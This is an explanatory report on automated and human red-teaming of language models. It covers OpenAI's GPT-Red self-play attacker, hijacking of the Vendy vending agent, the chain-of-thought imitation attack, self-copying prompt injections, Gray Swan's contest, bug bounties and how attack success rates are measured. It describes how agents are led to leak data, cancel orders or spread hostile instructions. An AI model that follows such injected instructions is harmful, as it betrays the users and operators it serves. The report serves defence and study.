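When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent against it and looked for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards. After one such discovery, OpenAI retrained the agent and had released the new version to all Atlas users by 22 December. The company can also use real attackers' methods in the same process.

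OpenAI published no success rates for the old and new agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had also warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

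In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger version of this approach. Its researchers had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year, and OpenAI had already used weaker versions to train earlier models. This practice began with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), but with GPT-5.2 according to the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders learn at the same time by competing. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. To produce enough varied scenarios, the researchers took ordinary tasks from the training of other models and added an opening for an attack to each. For example, if the defender's task was to summarize a user's week, GPT-Red might be allowed to rewrite the description of one calendar event.

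Each round of training then follows these steps:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red sees part of the task, usually the user's latest message and the text that it may change.
3. It writes an attack, tests it on the defender a limited number of times, and revises it.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
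5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
6. Both models receive their rewards, and the training updates their weights.

The rules in each scenario make up its threat model. In indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few unprotected files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. A check may also require the attack to fit the format of an ordinary tool result or stay under a certain length. The information that GPT-Red gets is less realistic. After a test, it sometimes sees the defender's full record. It often sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to each token, which would help it detect attacks that nearly worked.

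The rewards depend on the kind of attack:

| Kind of attack | What GPT-Red controls | GPT-Red's aim | The defender's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | One lower-ranked message | Make the defender break a higher-ranked instruction | Keep to the higher-ranked instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | One tool result or a few files | Make the defender carry out the hostile goal | Ignore the attack and finish the user's task |
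| Jailbreak | The user's messages | Get an answer as close as possible to a fully harmful one | Refuse, or answer safely |

The requirement to finish the user's task keeps the defender from simply learning to ignore every email and web page.

### Why the defenders also learn

Wallace and colleagues tested self-play in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection. They trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test and revise them, and a model that learned during training. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

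During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a method that worked, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions. Later versions of the attacker also did better against almost every earlier version of the defender, so the attacker had not lost its old skills. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

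In early runs with a single learning defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to probe each one. The researchers trained one attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model.

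These experiments support the design, but they used smaller models and narrower tasks than the final run. OpenAI has not shown how well an attacker would have performed if trained with the same computing power but without self-play.

The final run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls it the largest published safety training run, but gives no figure for the computing power. Wallace and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 that also trained attackers and defenders together, and present their contribution as a large increase in both scale and the range of scenarios.

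OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it releases because the training deliberately gives GPT-Red harmful skills. The released models learn from its attacks without learning to produce them. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that an outsider could not easily train an equivalent from the published idea. This is plausible given the cost, but outsiders can still automate some attacks without GPT-Red. OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, did about as well as human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test its attacks.

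### GPT-Red against people and products

OpenAI's best-known result comes from recreating a 2025 public competition in which people tried to hijack GPT-5.1 with hostile instructions in outside material. OpenAI removed the human attacks from the scenarios and had GPT-Red write new ones against the same model. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

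The gap is large enough that GPT-Red was very probably the better attacker in this setting, but how much better is uncertain. The announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes a comparison of average attack success rates. If 13% is an average over many human attacks, the participants together may have found a way past GPT-5.1 in far more than 13% of the scenarios. GPT-Red also had tools for testing its attacks, and GPT-5.5 improved significantly when it got the same tools, so training accounts for only part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

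GPT-Red also attacked a working product. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs, had installed an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, called Vendy, talked to customers, ordered stock and set prices. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing in July.

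This is good evidence that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real system. But it involved only one agent, and a real thief might not have such a close simulation of the agent.

In another test, GPT-Red tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios that were not in its training. The agent was a version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red could work through the scenarios in any order and use what it learned in one to attack the next. For comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 with the same tools, and it repeated the test three times with each attacker. The two did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones. Because both had the same tools, this test shows more clearly than the competition did that GPT-Red's training made it a better attacker.

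It is less clear whether GPT-Red invented a new kind of attack. One of its methods disguises hostile text as the target's own chain of thought, so that the target treats a false statement as something it has already checked. After MIT Technology Review published its article, another group of researchers said they had found a very similar method around the same time, for a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found the method before the group first wrote about it, and updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. Whichever came first, GPT-Red found a serious weakness without copying a published attack.

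### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000, so an attacker who can try thousands of times could still succeed. On the company's hardest benchmark for such attacks, Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier, which OpenAI's announcement does not name. A sixfold reduction could mean a fall from 30% to 5% or from 0.3% to 0.05%, which would leave users with very different risks.

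Other tests of GPT-5.6 produced much higher failure rates:

| Test | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the copied competition, averaged over attempts | Below 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's chain of thought | About 4% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% |
| Attacks, datasets and subjects held out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |

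The last row comes from Wallace and colleagues' robustness figures for deliberately hard tests. They sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and saved the stronger half for testing. They also left some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of the training. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests without having trained on them, so it had not simply memorised the attacks. Grading mistakes and ambiguous tasks account for some of the remaining failures.

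By several measures, newer models resist attacks much better than older ones. Attacks that imitate the chain of thought succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on the original GPT-5, compared with fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. The 84% from the competition and the figure of below 4% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI describes one as a share of scenarios and the other as an average over attempts.

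According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, Sol is still about as vulnerable to stronger injections as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That would make GPT-5.6 a big improvement for OpenAI, but not obviously better than its competitors' models.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and most of them used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. An attacker descended from GPT-5.5 may also overlook weaknesses that it shares with its targets. A low success rate for GPT-Red therefore shows that the defence works against one strong attacker, but others may do better. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, after OpenAI corrected one grading mistake, but people had written those attacks for older models and could not adjust them. The attacks in Gray Swan's test, described earlier, came from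 outside OpenAI and succeeded much more often against Sol, though that test allowed several attempts at each scenario.

GPT-Red's results are also weak evidence about whether a model would help someone build weapons. In direct prompt injection tests, the defender may only have to keep a number secret or follow a format. A model could become excellent at this and still answer a disguised question about a pathogen. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on other attacks. This gap is significant because human red-teamers have beaten several published defences through conversation alone.

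OpenAI reports that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards during work on GPT-5.6, and that the company improved the safeguards to address them. It did not publish how many jailbreaks it found or how many could still be found afterward.

Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the results very promising but expected human expertise to remain important. OpenAI already combines human and automated red-teaming by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person found and asking it for every variation. This suits the evidence so far, since GPT-Red is extremely persistent once it has a method, while people are still better at some kinds of attack, especially those that develop over a conversation.

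### Other companies' tools

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, describes Google DeepMind's own programme. The company continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and uses the results to make the model more resistant. Wallace and colleagues place this among earlier work that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. Their description comes from a competitor, but it is informed, because Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both papers.

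Anthropic's internal system for finding jailbreaks, described earlier, attacks classifiers for biological weapons, a danger that GPT-Red's published results mostly leave out. Anthropic has published less about how its system works, however. For prompt injection, Anthropic has used an automated attacker called Shade. The figures given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface come from tests with Shade. According to Superalign, which relays Anthropic's results, extra safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not.

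Researchers at Meta have also trained attackers and defenders together. Wallace and colleagues cite one of Meta's papers, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), as a precedent for how they set up GPT-Red's jailbreak training.

Organisations that can't afford to train an attacker can use free software. In 2024, Microsoft released PyRIT, a toolkit that its red team had developed. A tester uses PyRIT to connect an attacker model, a target and a judge, and chooses how the attacker should proceed. The results depend heavily on those choices, so a test with PyRIT could be anything from a quick check to a serious attempt to break a system.

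Garak, another free tool, can scan a model with fixed sets of attacks. In one test recorded by AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b resisted 253 of 256 attempts to hijack it with a long prompt. A fixed scan is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking whether an update has brought back an old weakness. However, a high score does not show how a model will respond to attacks that the scan leaves out. In OpenAI's 2025 contest, which targeted the same model, researchers found the attack that imitates a chain of thought.

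### Prompt injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its automated red-teaming had found prompt injections that cause an agent to copy the hostile instructions into its own emails, files or messages, where other agents may read them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared these injections to a computer worm and saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

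OpenAI found self-spreading prompt injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report. In addition to the usual goals, the injection had to make the agent repeat it somewhere that others could see. An attacker based on GPT-5.4 mini found versions that spread through email and files when the agent ran on the same model. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 found an attack that led another copy of GPT-5.5 through several apparently relevant Slack messages before that copy passed the instructions on.

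Copying changes how much a given success rate matters. Suppose every hijacked agent sends the injection to 20 other agents. If 1% of them obey it, each hijacked agent hijacks 0.2 more on average, and the attack soon dies out. If 10% obey, each hijacks two more, and the attack spreads. At the 10% rate, limiting every agent to five outgoing messages would reduce the average from two to 0.5, which would stop the spread without making any single agent more resistant.

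OpenAI is responding by including self-copying among the goals in GPT-Red's training, which it expects will make future models more resistant to such attacks. It had not published results to support this by the end of September. CBINEWS says the training could instead teach models to carry out such attacks less visibly, but gives no evidence that this has happened. Cross reports that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write to shared systems and what they can send out. These limits would still help if an attacker found an injection that GPT-Red had missed.

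## What do human red-teamers and bounty programmes add?

People have to decide which dangers an automated attacker should look for and what counts as a successful attack. Outside experts, public competitions and bounty programmes help developers do this, and participants also find attacks themselves. Developers have to show these outsiders unreleased models or dangerous answers, so many programmes strictly limit what participants may say afterwards. Some researchers now object to those limits.

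### How a human campaign works

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its new models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a red-teaming campaign.

Staff start with a threat model and ask what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who would cause the harm. The answers determine which outside experts they invite. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk of a model seeking power for GPT-4, while experience with misleading images and stereotypes mattered more for DALL-E 3. Staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside experts can then extend the testing to other areas.

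OpenAI also has to choose which version of the model the testers will attack:

| Version | What it helps to find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do at worst | Harder to use, and unlike the product |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Gaps in its refusal training | Still unlike the product |
| Unreleased model with filters as well | Weaknesses in the surrounding system | May lack monitoring and account enforcement |
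| Released product | How well all the safeguards work together | Users already have access |

The meaning of a finding depends on whether the tester had an early model or the finished product. An output filter added later might stop a dangerous answer that a tester got from an early model. If testers have only the finished product, the filter may block every answer, so they never learn how much the model knows.

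Testers then receive instructions, which may be open-ended or name particular subjects and threats. They may test the model through an API for running prompts automatically, the ordinary product, or a special website that shows several answers side by side. For each finding, they usually record the conversation, the kind of harm, how serious they think it is and why.

Afterwards, staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy. Sometimes no policy applies, as when testers found that GPT-4o, which can speak, occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built safeguards against this and tests to check that the model uses only its approved voices.

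OpenAI also turns findings into automated tests that it can rerun on later versions. A few testers of DALL-E 3 found ways to make it produce sexual images, images of self-harm and misleading pictures. OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of their prompts as examples, and GPT-4 wrote many more. A classifier then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it safely.

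Campaigns of this kind are expensive, and their results go out of date as the developer changes the model. Ahmad and colleagues also mention that testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage over competitors.

### What people notice

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives eight lessons from this work, including that people remain essential to red-teaming.

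Human red-teamers are needed partly because judging whether an answer is dangerous takes expertise. Microsoft's team found that a language model can reliably recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. An automatic judge might rate a long technical answer about a pathogen as dangerous even though a biologist would see that one wrong step makes it useless. A short answer might look harmless but supply the one fact an attacker lacked. Ahmad and colleagues warn that fewer people will know enough to make these judgements as models improve.

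People also find ways to attack a product that a tool aimed only at the model would miss. In one operation, Microsoft's red-teamers used prompt injections in a language that is rare in training data to learn about an application's internal functions. They then used another injection to make the application write a program that called those functions, and ran it to extract private data. A different product had an outdated video-processing component that was vulnerable to a familiar software attack, which did not require fooling a model.

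Knowledge of real attackers helps too, because they often use simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing filter, mostly through tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. They also observe that handwritten jailbreaks spread much more widely on internet forums than text strings optimised by algorithms. In one of Microsoft's own tests, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the request appeared inside a picture. A developer that tests only with sophisticated algorithms could miss these simple attacks.

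Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm, such as someone who is grieving or thinking about self-harm. These conversations involve no attack, so an attack success rate would not reveal a bad response. The red-teamers must consider how the reply would affect a person in that state, and Microsoft is writing guidelines for this with experts in psychology and medicine. The work exposes red-teamers to disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them stop when they need to and giving them mental health support.

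Human testing sometimes shows that safeguards work better than expected. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English, their refusals and jailbreak resistance carried over well to the other languages, although the later stages of training had used only English. These are all widely written languages, so the result does not contradict the weaknesses others have found in rarer ones.

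The lessons are one team's account of its own work, illustrated with cases it selected, and Microsoft did not compare people and automated tools on the same task. In OpenAI's comparison, described earlier, GPT-Red easily beat human attackers, but that was a prompt injection contest, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. People's advantage is probably greatest on tasks where success is hard to define, and those tasks are hard to turn into a contest.

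### Two thousand attackers and 22 agents

A public competition draws on a crowd rather than a small group of chosen experts. Gray Swan ran a large one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the Institute, describes the results.

Participants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. Each model acted as an agent with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun although it had information that its user was 14. In another, the attacker had to trick a medical assistant into revealing someone else's records. Participants could attack through the chat or hide instructions in material that the agent would read. An AI judge gave quick decisions, which participants could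 appeal to human experts. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model.

Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempted attacks, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The success rate was about 3.4% by attempt and averaged 12.7% by session. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Indirect attacks, which come through outside material, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest when the aim was a forbidden action, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct attacks 4.2%. This supports treating prompt injection as a separate problem from jailbreaks.

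Beaumont (2025), the Institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the exercise had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. The number of distinct weaknesses must be much smaller, because participants reused successful attacks. One template, which needed only a new harmful task inserted each time, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones.

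The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks were already known to work on some model, so these figures overstate what a typical attacker would achieve. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones have done much better against Gray Swan's attacks.

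The competition also bears on whether GPT-Red invented the attack that imitates a model's chain of thought. Some participants used at least a simple version of it several months before the August 2025 contest that figured in the dispute over who found it first.

Gray Swan now holds such contests regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, describes a series on indirect prompt injection that held rounds in late 2025 and in several months of 2026, with help from the UK institute, its American counterpart and major developers.

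### What the bounty programmes pay for

Hijacking an agent in a simulation doesn't help anyone build a weapon, so a company can open a contest like Gray Swan's to almost anyone. A contest for biological jailbreaks is riskier, because a successful entry contains dangerous information. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who can enter theirs.

Under the March 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants join through HackerOne and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They also get free access to a model with the same classifiers as the company's latest one. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Its staff judge this using an internal rubric. The programme also lets Anthropic check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

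OpenAI made its own bounty programme permanent on 9 July 2026. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, with smaller awards at its discretion, and moved the programme to GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). In the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt to get answers to five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. An entry that got the model to answer could therefore still fail if a filter flagged it.

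For cyberattacks, Anthropic set up a much more open scheme after it restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, and has drafted a severity scale to help grade such reports. The three programmes differ in almost every respect:

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
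| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | Covered by the agreement | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

Rewards for biology jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for breaking its first prototype and up to $25,000 in 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI's top prize in 2025 was also $25,000, for a prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions in its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*. Higher rewards might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that the companies want more people to look.

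Even so, most participants earn little. Anthropic paid out $55,000 after its public demonstration in 2025, or about $15 for each hour people spent on it, and most of them won nothing. A skilled professional would need some other reason to take part, such as interest in the problem or public credit, though strict confidentiality removes much of the credit.

### The argument over secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a person who discovers a dangerous jailbreak often has no good way to report it. Both have tried to do so. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both work in a field that would benefit from the changes they propose.

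They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from any flaw-reporting programmes they had. SpaceXAI directed people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

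Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of Anthropic needs a small correction, because the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lets people outside the bounty programme report jailbreaks by email. But the right team may not read an emailed report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have often had to contact people they knew at a company to get attention.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's second complaint is about the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal any jailbreak without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. They say it is unclear whether someone in OpenAI's programme who finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude and Gemini may warn Anthropic and Google. The public also can't learn how often these programmes find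 serious weaknesses or how long the companies take to fix them. Some capable people refuse to sign, and others post their jailbreaks on X.

The companies also grade the reports themselves. A company that advertises its resistance to outside attack has a reason to decide that a jailbreak was not quite universal, and a participant who disagrees cannot check the decision against the company's private rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers have disputed the severity of FAR.AI's findings, but they do not document a company knowingly grading one too low. They also suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered because they fear a written record would help someone sue them. This is possible, but understaffing could also explain the lack of replies.

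Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Its argument has some merit, since a programmer can often correct a software flaw with a single change, while training a model against one jailbreak may leave many variations that still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which it trained within weeks of learning about a jailbreak, is some evidence for their view, although the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often.

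Google's point is a better argument against promising a quick fix than against accepting detailed reports, because the longer a company needs to solve a problem, the more reason it has to learn about it early. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they could not describe the method that produced it.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a working jailbreak can help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a general description helps an attacker much less than a working prompt. Disclosure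 still carries more risk than it would for ordinary software. A jailbreak may also work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and no waiting period would be long enough for those.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a company can accept reports without a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic launched it after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Another explanation is that security researchers already expect to publish flaws once a company has had time to fix them, while biologists have good reasons to be more careful. The programme also pays nothing, so it doesn't show whether a company would offer large rewards on the same terms.

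### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rubrics, keep their programmes open all year and share jailbreaks with one another. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would check the researcher's identity, grade the report against a common standard with help from outside experts, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, it would help the researcher publish safely and would pay a reward from a fund supported by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how quickly each company had fixed them.

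Their model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies, and no single company can suppress a report there indefinitely.

Some of the infrastructure for reporting AI flaws already exists. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for better legal and practical protection for outside researchers and a shared system for their reports. The same community released such a system, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. Its makers, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations separately. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), compares 12 existing systems and says that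 organisations rarely share the reports they receive with others who need them.

To report a flaw through FLARE-AI, a person fills in a form that has six compulsory fields and can expand to about 30 if the case requires it. The software then suggests which developers, security bodies and public databases should receive the report, and produces a machine-readable version for them. The person can change the list of recipients before sending the report. FLARE-AI's makers consulted Anthropic, Google and others while designing it.

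The CERT Coordination Center is one possible recipient of a FLARE-AI report. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there can review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities.

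FLARE-AI collects and delivers reports, but does not cover the rest of the proposal. It does not pay researchers or oblige companies to respond. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that at launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A full clearing house for biological jailbreaks would also need better security than an ordinary reporting service, because its files would contain working methods for getting past several companies' safeguards at once.

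Since August, companies have put more money into finding flaws other than biological jailbreaks. On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched its competition site for attacks on agents with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, for prompt injections against agent software already in use. This bounty may be part of the same relaunch. OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary software flaws to as much as $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times its top reward for a biological jailbreak, though only an exceptional report would earn the full $172,000. None of these changes loosens the confidentiality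 rules for biological jailbreaks or gives outsiders a say in how companies grade those jailbreaks.

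## How is resistance measured, and can it ever be complete?

Attackers' success rate in Gray Swan's 2025 competition was much higher when counted by session than by attempt, but a company cannot learn from either figure how often a criminal would get through. A success rate describes one group of attackers working under one set of rules against one version of a system, and it can change a great deal if any of these changes.

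### What a success rate depends on

An attack success rate is an estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial. The patients in a trial represent a wider population, and the prompts in a jailbreak test represent a wider range of harmful requests. Doctors would not compare survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found similar mismatches in well-known jailbreak studies. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same thing and both do so accurately. Testers therefore need to settle four questions in advance:

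- What kind of answer counts as harmful?
- Which harmful requests should the test represent?
- How much time, money, information and access does the attacker have?
- How do the results of separate attempts combine into one score?

Access alone can make a large difference, and an automated attacker such as GPT-Red often has information that ordinary users lack.

The judge's errors matter more as successful attacks become rarer. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also counts 3% of failed attacks as successes. If 100 of 1,000 attacks really work, the judge counts 127. If only 20 work, it counts about 49, more than twice the true number. A developer that had cut real successes by 80% would appear to have cut them by about 60%.

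### What happens over many attempts

OpenAI's lowest failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.05% per attempt. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the table shows, and one whose account the developer closes after 50 attempts will do worse. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose one request in 20 has a 1% chance of success per attempt and the others have none, which again gives an average of 0.05%. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular request and tries it 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of getting it. An attacker who would accept an answer to any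 of them can spread the 1,000 attempts over all the requests, which brings the chance back to 39%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that the chance of success varies between requests along a particular family of curves. From the share of requests that an attack has broken after *n* attempts each, they predict the share it will break after a larger number, *N*:

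$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, and α is a number estimated from the test results. A low α means many requests are very hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. If an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it should break about 84% within 1,000. If every request were equally vulnerable, the figure would be over 99.9%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

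They also found that the attack that works better on the first attempt may not work better later. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes small random changes to a prompt started behind a more sophisticated attack but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. A test that allows only one attempt could therefore lead a developer to work on the wrong problem.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works every time. A prompt that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in all ten. The stricter count is more informative about an attacker who needs answers to a long series of questions and can't easily tell a bad answer from a good one.

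### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed benchmark applies the same attacks to every model, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions. It becomes less useful as models improve. If two models resist all 200 attacks in a set, the results can't show which is stronger, and either model could still fail on about 1.5% of similar attacks. Published prompts can also end up in training data, so a model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming better at resisting new ones.

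The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks from red-teaming exercises, in which the attacker responds to what the model does. The two can give very different results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. They especially object to testing new defences with old prompts that worked on earlier models, since a developer can usually defeat any one fixed attack. But adaptive tests are harder to compare, because a low success rate may mean that the attackers were unskilled or stopped too early.

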